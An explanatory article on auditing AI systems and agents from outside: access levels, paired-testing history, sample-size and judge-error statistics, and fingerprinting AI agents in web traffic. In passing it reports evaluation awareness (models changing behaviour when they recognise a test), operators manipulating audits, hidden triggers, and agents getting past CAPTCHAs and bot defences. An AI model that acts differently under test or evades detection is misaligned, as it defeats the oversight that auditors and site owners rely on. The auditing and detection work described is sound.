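# Auditing foreign and corporate AI agents from outside

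## What an outside audit is

An outside audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic test of a stated claim about that system by someone who neither built it nor runs it. The auditor may be a regulator, a newspaper, a university laboratory or a campaign group. The system may belong to a foreign developer, a large platform or someone who wants to stay anonymous. The auditor usually cannot inspect the system's internals and has to draw conclusions from its behavior.

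The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots from outside in October 2025. Voters were asking chatbots which party to choose in the parliamentary election of 29 October, and the authority considered the chatbots' workings unclear and hard to verify. Its staff invented 1,500 voters, each with a set of policy preferences, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok for the three parties that suited each one best, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). For comparison, they used two established online voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Either the hard-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot, according to the authority's own release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Several other parties hardly ever appeared, even for invented voters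 whose positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025). The authority stressed that nobody had biased the bots deliberately, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025).

In this case, the auditor was the authority. The operator is the company, state or person that runs the audited system, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT. Each chatbot runs on a model, the trained neural network that produces the text. Outsiders reach the model through an endpoint, the network address where a service accepts queries and returns answers. The audit tested the claim that a chatbot's first choice fits the voter's stated preferences.

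An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as browsing, buying, posting or running code, rather than only answer questions. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the harness and model together. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, says that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses are designed differently. So a fault in one company's shopping agent is weak evidence about another company's agent, even if both run on the same model.

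Agents' reports of their own actions are also unreliable. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may finish by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The operator's engineers can query that database, but an outside auditor needs other evidence, perhaps a confirmation from the airline. Agents' results vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), so a single screenshot of a success or failure shows very little about how reliable the agent is.

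### Who audits, and for whom

People often use the word "audit" more loosely than the definition above. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, complain that it is now applied to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies that only measure accuracy. Auditors also vary widely. Regulators audit to enforce the law or, like the Dutch authority, to warn the public. Government institutes test models and advise ministers, academics test them to publish, and commercial assessors test them for a fee.

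Journalists and campaign groups have produced some of the best-known cases. ProPublica, an American newsroom, investigated COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. It reported that the tool's false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were flagged as likely to, was higher for Black defendants (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*). The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, ran members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored its recommended confidence threshold of 99%. The group replied that it had used 80% because that was the product's default setting. Vecchione and colleagues favour testing under actual rather than ideal conditions of use. Vadlamani and colleagues also count ordinary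 users as auditors, because users run into failures that no tester had thought to look for.

An auditor's independence matters more than their job title. A company's own staff can see more of its system than anyone else, but they answer to the people whose work they are judging. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a test run by the product team itself an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise and reserve the word "audit" for the work of a unit with some power of its own. A contractor counts as an outside auditor, but one who depends on the company for payment and access has a reason to be lenient. An independent third party can choose the question and publish the answer without the company's permission, but usually sees much less. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that developers did most evaluation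 of proprietary models in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively. The external auditors whom developers invited in were mostly limited to sending queries and reading the replies.

### Four kinds of access

An auditor's access to a system limits what they can find out. The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing, and Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box". The last column of the table applies each kind of access to the Dutch voting test. Only the first row describes something the authority found; the others are illustrations.

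| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal about the voting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing more | Two parties come first in over half the answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal values as well, such as the probabilities of the words produced | Whether a missing party was a near runner-up or never had a chance |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers set in training) and activations (the values it computes while answering), with the freedom to retrain it | Which internal features push the answer towards one party |
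| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the model: training data, code, logs, documents and staff | Whether the company's own tests had already found the skew |

Black-box access, which only lets an auditor send queries, shows what a system does but much less reliably why. The auditor cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the operator's input and output filters, so a refusal may come from either. White-box access allows experiments on the model itself, such as fine-tuning, which is a short course of further training. If a few hours of fine-tuning bring out a dangerous skill that the model had never displayed, the model probably had the skill already.

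Outside-the-box access, such as access to design documents or training data, is separate from access to the model itself. An auditor might hold every design document and still be unable to query the system, or have the weights and know nothing about the training data. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy it. They argue in "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" that queries alone are not enough, a question on which companies and researchers disagree.

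According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically get white-box access, trusted third parties get grey-box access, regulators get something between the two, and outside researchers, campaigners and users get black-box access. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can run and inspect a copy without asking once the developer has published the parameters. Several prominent Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish theirs, so an outsider may be able to examine a foreign model more closely than a domestic one. However, the copy does not include the harness, the filters or the training data, and it may differ from the version the developer serves to its customers.

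### From paired testers to platform audits

Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, trace paired testing to 1953 and 1954, two decades before the government studies that often get the credit. A civil rights committee in East Manhattan sent a Black tester or couple to ask an estate agent about apartments of a certain type, then sent a white tester to the same office with the same request. The committee treated any difference in treatment as evidence of discrimination, which it found at 22 of the 27 firms it visited. In later studies, researchers drew advertisements at random, gave both testers matching incomes and households, usually randomised who went first, and had each tester write up the visit without talking to the other. In 1982 the US Supreme Court upheld such tests as a tool for enforcing fair housing law.

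Sending people is expensive, and no two people differ only in race. Correspondence studies solve both problems by sending letters, or later e-mails, from invented applicants whose names signal a group. A British study of job discrimination did this first, in 1970. Because the applicants are invented, researchers can assign the names at random, whereas they can't assign a real tester's race. But these studies usually cover only part of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues report that of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring covered by one review, only 13 followed the applicant as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination happens after the first reply. An audit of a hiring model has the same gap if it examines the model's shortlist but not what the manager does with it.

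Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed adapting housing discrimination audits to internet platforms. They noted that housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was and had little interest in any individual landlord, whereas a platform audit singles out a named company, often one with most of the market. This makes it more like investigative reporting or a prosecution than a survey, and the company can be expected to fight back. They described five audit designs.

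In a *code audit*, the researcher obtains the algorithm and reads it. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and reading it may not help much. Reddit published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did. Much of a system's behaviour appears only when the code runs on its data. Reading the code helps even less with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from its weights rather than from lines that a person can read.

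In a *noninvasive user audit*, the auditor asks real users what the platform showed them. This disturbs nothing, but without an experiment the auditor can't be sure what caused a pattern, the sample has to include the groups that matter, and people misremember. Automatic recording avoids the memory problem. The Markup, a news organisation, had a panel of volunteers install a custom browser that tracked what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Data donation, in which users give the auditor their own records, is also a noninvasive user audit. Diakopoulos rates such records above simulated ones because they capture what real people experienced.

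In a *scraping audit*, the researcher sends a platform many automated requests and collects the results. A journalist at The Atlantic counted 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix this way. In a *sock puppet audit*, the researcher's programs pose as users, through false accounts if necessary, so that the researcher can vary one trait at a time, as in the correspondence studies. The Dutch authority did something similar with its invented voters. Both designs seemed legally risky in the United States in 2014, and sock puppets also feed false data into the system. For those reasons, Sandvig and colleagues preferred the fifth design, the *crowdsourced audit*, in which the researcher pays or persuades a large number of real people to act as testers, although this costs more per test than using software.

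### Hidden operators and open platforms

All five designs assume that the auditor knows whose system it is. This is normally true of a platform, because the company puts its name on the product and hides only how the product works. The first large commercial example predates the web. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on most airlines. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they set the display rules to favour American's flights. Travel agents and competitors began to notice American flights at the top of the list that were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. When questioned in Congress, the airline's president, Robert Crandall, testified that favouring its own flights was the reason it had built the system.

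SABRE also shows that paired testing can miss some kinds of bias. One of the airline's techniques was to choose ranking criteria, such as particular connecting points, that suited its own timetable. The computer could then apply the same rule to every carrier and still favour one. A paired test would not have revealed this, because two flights identical in everything but the airline's name would have ranked the same. *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* notes that in housing, too, testers cannot detect a policy that a firm applies uniformly, even if it puts one group at a disadvantage. To catch that kind of bias, an auditor has to compare results across the whole market or obtain the rules. Auditing is also difficult because what platforms show people changes constantly and soon disappears, a problem that Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) treat as central in *Auditing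 Algorithms*.

A hostile operator hides that the system exists, or who runs it. Someone running a thousand AI-written accounts on a social network wants readers to believe they belong to a thousand people. Someone who sends an agent to break into a ministry's servers wants the ministry to notice nothing, or to blame somebody else. The auditor has no product page to read or endpoint to query, only the traces the agent leaves behind. An auditor who makes a mistake about suspicious accounts may accuse real people of being machines, whereas a mistake about a platform misdescribes a known company.

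Some targets fall in between, such as a shopping assistant that a well-known retailer openly runs on a model it does not name. The labels "foreign" and "corporate" describe who runs a system and do not imply fault. Auditors should apply the same tests and standard of proof to a Chinese laboratory as to an American platform.

An audit of a hidden operator begins with detection, which establishes that an AI agent is at work. One tool for this is the honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract and record unauthorised visitors. The auditor then tries to identify the agent by looking for a fingerprint, a pattern in outputs or behaviour that distinguishes one model or agent from others. An audit of a known platform can usually skip these stages and start with probing, which is all the Dutch authority did. If probing shows a pattern but not its cause, the auditor seeks deeper access, by agreement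 or under a law that grants it.

Much of this evidence comes through the operator, so the auditor must check whether any of it was staged. Operators may give auditors different answers from those ordinary users get, which is called audit manipulation. A model may also recognise a test on its own and change its behaviour, which is called evaluation awareness.

The last step is a remedy. As Diakopoulos puts it, audits supply information, and others have to act on it. In SABRE's case, the US Civil Aeronautics Board acted by requiring the operators of every airline reservation system, from 1984, to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to order flights and how much weight they gave to each.

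## Turning a suspicion into a claim that can be tested

Suppose a Turkish community group in Germany suspects that a bank's chat assistant refuses requests more often when the customer has a Turkish name. Screenshots from several customers can't settle the matter, because the assistant refuses some requests from everyone, and customers with German names may have had the same trouble without reporting it. The group needs a number that could support or contradict its suspicion: the share of requests that the assistant refuses under Turkish names, minus the share of the same requests that it refuses under German names.

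An audit's conclusion can depend on which measure the auditor chooses. ProPublica based its case against COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, on false positive rates. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another definition, calibration, which requires a given risk score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a re-analysis that confirmed both claims. An auditor should therefore name the measure and explain why it captures the harm before anyone has results to defend.

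### Comparisons and matched inputs

The auditor also has to choose a comparison. Comparing two groups of customers tests for unequal treatment, which is the accusation here. Comparing the assistant with another bank's would show whether the fault is common in the industry. Comparing results with those from an earlier date can show that an update made things worse, if somebody kept records from before it. If the bank has promised that fewer than one request in 1,000 will fail, the auditor can test that promise without a second group.

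The standard way to compare groups is the matched-pair design, which adapts the correspondence study to a chatbot. The auditor makes two copies of a request and changes only the name. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared refusal rates for different groups by inserting each group's name into templates for hostile requests, such as one for a dialogue belittling the group.

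If the copies differ in more than one feature, the auditor can't tell which one mattered. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) includes 30 criminal justice scenarios in which the two candidates differ in age, but in all 30 they also differ in race, so the results can't show which of the two made a model favour one candidate. Names pose a similar problem because a name may suggest social class as well as ethnicity. Auditors can reduce this problem by using several names for each group and testing every request with every name.

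Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, put 40 names on each of 12 applications in hiring, lending and medical triage, and sent 40,726 requests to five models. In a smaller check on reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the Black and white names were on different sets of applications. On applications that had both, the difference shrank to 0.01.

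They also found that showing a model the matched copies side by side reveals nothing, because the models ranked otherwise identical applications as ties every time, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby. When the applications did vary in quality, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, although the data were not enough to establish that position mattered more than demographics. The community group should therefore send each copy in a fresh conversation, in random order.

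### Fixing the plan in advance

The group then has to decide what counts as a refusal. A flat "I can't help with that" is easy to classify, but a reply that asks for needless details is harder. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counted such stalling as refusal because the user doesn't get the service either way. It used an automatic keyword rule, which reviewers checked by hand on 504 cases. The rule missed three refusals and raised no false alarms when compared with one reviewer's labels. Auditors who settle borderline cases after seeing the results can unintentionally bias the findings in either direction.

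Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting any data, the auditor files a dated plan stating the measure, the inputs, the scoring rule, the number of requests and what result would count as a difference. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends preregistration for AI safety tests and points to drug trials, where failures such as thalidomide led regulators to require it. An auditor who doesn't want to warn the bank can publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that lets anyone confirm later that the text has not changed. The bank will probably attack the method, and Diakopoulos observes that a rigorous method leaves an audited company less room to contest the findings.

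The group will need a trial run to find ambiguous requests and adjust the scoring rule. It should save the final test cases for the final test and leave out the requests in the original screenshots, which it noticed only because the assistant had refused them. Kaur also wants independent bodies to hold test sets under controlled access, because public test sets stop being informative over time.

### How many requests are enough

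Suppose the assistant's true refusal rate is 10% for requests under Turkish names and 5% for requests under German names. The group wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference. It tests at the 5% significance level, which means it accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. It can calculate n, the number of requests needed under each set of names, in four steps.

1. Observed rates bounce around the true rate. For a true rate p, the variance of the observed rate is p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the gap between two independent rates is the sum of their variances, and its square root, the standard error, is the typical size of the bounce.

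2. If names made no difference, both groups would have the average rate of 7.5%. The standard error of the gap would be √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925/n), or 0.3725/√n. Chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. The group therefore sets its threshold at 1.96 × 0.3725/√n.

3. If the suspicion is right, the observed gap will centre on 0.05, with a standard error of √((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95)/n), or 0.3708/√n. On a bell curve, 80% of results lie above the point 0.842 standard errors below the centre. For an 80% chance of success, the threshold has to sit at that point.

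4. The distance from zero to the threshold and the distance from the threshold to the centre must therefore add up to 0.05:

0.05 = (1.96 × 0.3725 + 0.842 × 0.3708)/√n

This gives √n = 20.85 and n = 434.6, which rounds up to 435 requests per group, or 870 in all. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and p̄ for their average, the general formula, which *Statistical primer* also gives, is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

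Medical researchers use the same calculation. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* applies it to the same two percentages, for repeat surgery on broken ankles, and gets 433. The difference is due to rounding.

With 435 requests per group, the auditors should expect about 44 refusals under Turkish names and 22 under German ones, and a gap of about 15 would reach the threshold. With only 100 per group, they would miss the difference nearly three times in four. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 10% against 7.5%, takes about 2,000 requests per group. The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated, but in a matched design, a request on a touchy subject will tend to be refused under either name. This makes the gap less noisy, so 435 is usually more than needed.

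### When nothing goes wrong

Some promises are about failures that should almost never happen. Suppose the bank says that its assistant does not reveal other customers' balances, and 300 attempts to extract one all fail. An assistant that leaks in 1% of attempts would still pass about one such audit in twenty, because the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

After n clean trials, the auditor finds the highest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The exact version in *R-BED* (2026) requires 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

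Tests of ordinary size can easily miss rare failures. AdvBench, a widely used safety test, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of showing no failures on a test of that size. Any report of zero failures therefore has to include the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% published without a denominator might not even mean exactly zero, since the developer may have rounded.

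If an expert sends an agent a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole exchange as one trial. A second trial starts from scratch with a different tester or random seed.

### Rewordings and repeated looks

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the community group writes 44 requests and words each one ten different ways, it will have about 435 messages but much less information than that many independent messages would give, because the assistant will tend to treat versions of the same request alike. The usual correction divides the number of messages by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten versions and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 435 messages give about as much information as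 229 independent ones.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses as if they were independent, but they came from the same 350 prompts, reused across models and settings. By its own later estimate, they were equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, so its published margins of error were less than half as wide as they should have been. The main effects survived a more careful analysis. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), drawing test questions from fewer templates cut the share of nominal confidence intervals that contained the true score from 99% to 54%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analysing the difference within each pair and grouping pairs that share a scenario.

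Running many tests causes a different problem. If the group tested 20 nationalities at the 5% level and the assistant treated them all alike, the group would still have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests were independent. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, and none was significant after a standard correction for that number. One of them, a slight advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings, would have counted as significant if they had tested nothing else.

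### An unstable instrument

Chat models choose their words partly at random. The sample-size formula already allows for this, as long as each request is new and gets one reply. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero does not remove it. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the arithmetic slightly, sometimes enough to change which word the model chooses. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, cites a test in which the model Qwen3 235B gave 80 different completions in 1,000 attempts at temperature zero.

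Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ran into this instability while trying to find out whether a model could judge from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They preregistered minimum standards for the model as a measuring instrument and committed to stopping if it fell short.

In their first campaign, Zhu and Zhang had a model rate four solutions to each of 80 problems. They repeated a tenth of the measurements and compared how the model ordered the solutions each time, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They required a median of 0.90 and got 0.40. In the second campaign, they had a model rank ten solutions at a time, then resent 100 requests, byte for byte, at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, and 78% did. The logs of both runs contained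 no sign of a problem, since every request got a valid reply and the model name never changed.

Part of the instability came from their own design. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was nothing to rank and tiny fluctuations changed the order. The rest came from the service. In a follow-up, 80.5% of rankings matched within a day and 80.0% between days, so waiting overnight was not the cause. Across four providers' endpoints, the share of matching rankings ranged from 74% to 88%. Zhu and Zhang then ran an open-weight model on their own server, where 98.7% of rankings matched while the server was quiet and 89% under heavy load. This shows that load can cause such instability, but not that it did so at the four providers.

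The study logged 52,988 request attempts, but its two main failures are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 replayed requests. It covers one narrow kind of task, and the researchers set some of the second campaign's rules after seeing early results. Still, it gives good reason to choose the scoring rule in advance. On the same 100 replays, the model's top choice matched 95% of the time and its ordering of any two solutions matched 98.6% of the time, so researchers who picked their measure afterwards could have called the instrument nearly stable. The study also shows that a preregistered threshold can be useless if nobody has measured the noise first. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither standard could be met.

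The bank audit is less fragile because a refusal rate is an average, so it does not depend on any one reply repeating exactly. The group should still measure the noise in that rate by sending the German-name requests twice and comparing the two results.

### Updates and rerouting

Companies also change their models without notice. An undated model name may point to a new version next week, and even a dated one fixes only the weights, not the software that serves them. The group should alternate Turkish and German names throughout the test, so that an update halfway through affects both. With each reply, it should record the time, the settings and the model name that the service returned. It should also check the provider's documentation against the service's behavior, because Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which the documentation contradicted what the service did, including a length limit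 that replies exceeded 39-fold.

An auditor who reaches a model through an intermediary may get the wrong model. Parikh checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Ninety-two matched the model they advertised, but one sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, another company's model. Hosts of the same model also used different settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before answering on nearly every call at 11 of 15 endpoints and on none at three. Sending every request to one host avoids mixing results from different hosts, but the finding then applies only to that host.

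### When a model does the scoring

Reading 870 replies by hand is tedious, so auditors often ask another model to classify them. Suppose this AI judge recognises 90% of real refusals but flags 10% of helpful replies as refusals. A true refusal rate of 10% would be measured as 18% (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10), and a true rate of 5% as 14%. The measured gap shrinks from five points to four and the results become noisier, so the auditor needs about 1,320 requests per group instead of 435.

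Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to undo this bias. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of helpful replies that it correctly passes. The correction is:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first group this gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or 10%. The auditor has to estimate the two error rates from replies that people have labelled, and those estimates add uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, which used a weaker judge, it took about 200 labelled replies to narrow a single rate to a range of ten percentage points.

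A judge that errs more often on one set of names is worse, because it can create a gap where none exists. If the assistant refused 5% of requests under both sets of names, but the judge wrongly flagged 10% of helpful replies to Turkish names and 5% of those to German names, the measured rates would be 14% and about 9%. The group can reduce this risk by removing the names before the judge sees the replies, and by checking the judge's errors separately for each set.

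Asking the same judge to rate an item repeatedly adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in human labels carry over into estimates of the judge's accuracy.

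### What a null result shows

Suppose the test finds no gap, with 33 refusals out of 435 for each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +3.5 percentage points. The auditors can reasonably say that a five-point gap is unlikely for requests like these, but a gap of two or three points remains possible. Reporting only that the difference was "not significant" would tell readers much less, since a test with 20 requests per group would almost always give the same result.

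Vohra and Ravikiran handled their own null result in this way. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models ranked some minority applicants up to 0.067 places lower. With extra hiring data, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 places, so an effect of the published size was unlikely in hiring. In lending and triage, their tests could not reliably detect effects smaller than 0.132 and 0.232 places respectively, so they could have missed an effect of that size. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test the method. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish the smallest planted effects from zero.

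A null result also covers only the kind of input the auditor sent. Kaur compared two standard safety tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. An auditor can't use a clean result on such a test to put a limit on failures in ordinary use unless they can show that the test prompts resemble real queries. The test would also miss audit manipulation and any behaviour that appears only when a message contains a hidden trigger.

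## Detecting AI agents in web traffic and network intrusions

A flight-booking site gets visits from people, simple scripts, and AI agents booking flights for people. Most agents use a real browser, so their visits look much like a person's. The site's owner can still look for signs of an agent, from the name a visitor declares to the way it moves the mouse.

### What a visit leaves behind

Honest bots identify themselves in the user agent string, a line of text that every browser sends to name itself and its operating system. They also obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages bots should leave alone. Both practices are voluntary. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that the user agent string of one agent, Crawl4AI, named an older browser version than the one it was running, by comparing the string with the version the browser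 reported to a script on the page.

**Network address and handshake**

An agent running on its user's laptop has the user's IP address. ChatGPT Agent runs in the cloud and always arrived through one company's network, whereas the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern used proxies in American homes, which spread each agent's visits over about 35 networks. Before a TLS-encrypted connection starts, the visitor's software sends an unencrypted list of the ciphers and extensions it supports. This list is a fingerprint of the networking software, but an agent that drives ordinary Chrome sends much the same list as a person using Chrome.

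**Headers.** Each request carries headers that describe what the browser is requesting and why. In tests reported in *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), 89% of Browser Use's requests had header combinations that no real browser would produce, such as a request for an embedded picture with a header implying that no page contains it.

**Browser features.** A script on a web page can read a visitor's screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 cores in the study by Fayolle and colleagues and in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026). No other agent in either study did so consistently.

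**Timing and actions.** Wang and colleagues also recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Manus averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keys. Claude for Chrome filled in text fields without pressing any keys, unless instructed to type. The agents moved down the page in jumps. People typed far more slowly and irregularly than any of the agents.

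### Testing the traces

All three teams built test websites, sent known agents to them and trained a classifier to tell the visitors apart. Wang and colleagues ran seven agents 1,000 times each on mock pages for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum, and had 56 students do the same tasks. Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents, along with older scraping and automation tools, to sites with different defences and analysed 1,383 visits. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers.

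The table shows how well each kind of evidence identified the visitor. Wang and colleagues' figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of cases caught and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. The other figures are accuracies.

| Evidence | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | 59.6% | – | – |
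| Handshake | 45.4% | 76.7% | – |
| Headers | counted with browser features | 82.0% | – |
| Browser features | 93.1% | – | 0.82 |
| Request timing | – | 85.7% | – |
| Actions on the page | – | 100% | 0.999 |
| All combined | 99.3% | 100% | 1.000 |

Actions worked best because they separated agents whose network traces were nearly identical. Kang and colleagues' classifier never identified Gemini correctly from the handshake alone, because Gemini's connections looked like Claude's and ChatGPT's. But actions take time to accumulate. After three requests, the combined evidence gave an F1 score of only a little over 0.6, which is a problem for a site that has to decide how to treat a visitor as soon as it arrives.

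Existing defences did much worse. Wang and colleagues report that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, detected one of their seven agents. The comparison favours their own classifier because they had trained it on those same seven agents. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw got past every defence, including two kinds of CAPTCHA, and so did Claude for Chrome with one of its two models. "Stealth" modes, meant to make an agent look human, often made it easier to spot. Crawl4AI's stealth mode, for instance, reported a browser permission as "default", which is not a standard value for that permission.

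The near-perfect scores apply only to the agents and conditions in each study. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their classifier on new versions of the agents or on agents missing from its training data. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months.

The human comparisons are weaker still. Fayolle and colleagues produced the human visits themselves, on two Linux machines. Kang and colleagues' 30 volunteers all used a researcher's laptop, to protect their privacy, so a classifier could learn to recognise the laptop instead of the people. When the researchers removed the features most closely tied to a particular machine or network, the F1 score for recognising people from the handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The score based on actions stayed at 1, which is reassuring, but with no false alarms in only 30 human visits, the true false positive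 rate could still be almost 10%, by the rule of three.

### Why most alarms can be false

A false positive rate that sounds small can ruin a detector when agents are rare. Suppose that 1% of a site's visits come from agents, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of people. Out of 10,000 visits:

- 100 come from agents, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 come from people, and the detector flags 198 of them.

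That makes 293 alarms, of which 95 are right, or 32%. Two out of three alarms accuse a person. If b is the share of visits that come from agents, s the share of agents caught and f the false positive rate, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The result depends heavily on b. If agents made 10% of the visits, 84% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare estimate that AI bots made up 8.7% of web page traffic in 2025, but that includes crawlers collecting training data and search results, so the share of browsing agents must have been lower. A site owner who uses 8.7% as b will therefore overestimate how often the alarms are correct.

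If agents make 1% of visits, a detector whose alarms are right 95% of the time can wrongly flag only about one human visit in 2,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating a false positive rate that low would take about 6,000 independent human visits without a false alarm. None of the three studies came close to that number. Kang and colleagues' test with 30 volunteers can barely rule out a false positive rate of 10%, at which only about one alarm in eleven would be right.

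A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first, but its mistakes were unrelated, applying it to the 293 flagged visits would leave about 90 agents and four people, so 96% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, a person whose password manager fills in a form produces no keystrokes, which may trigger both a typing test and a timing test. An owner who acts on a single alarm should therefore choose a response that does little harm to a person, such as an extra check, and make accusations only when there is independent evidence.

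### Recognising the model from its actions

A site's operator can know that a visitor is an agent, or even which product it is, without knowing which model is making the decisions. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether actions alone could identify the model. They put 14 models in the same harness and gave them questions to research on Wikipedia and products to find on Amazon. A script in the page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and the time between them, but no network data and none of the text the models generated.

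The classifier identified the right model far more often than the roughly 7% expected by chance. Its F1 score ranged from 45% for the hardest combination of model and task to 96% for the easiest, and most models scored above 70%. The most useful clues were how long the model took before its first action and how much the gaps between actions varied. Adding random delays greatly reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary visits, but one retrained on delayed visits recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where the models clicked and which keys they used.

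The fingerprint depends on both the model and the harness. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on one harness and tested it on another, it did little better than chance. Training on both harnesses brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. An auditor who wants to know which model a retailer's shopping agent uses would therefore need examples of the candidate models running in that harness or a similar one.

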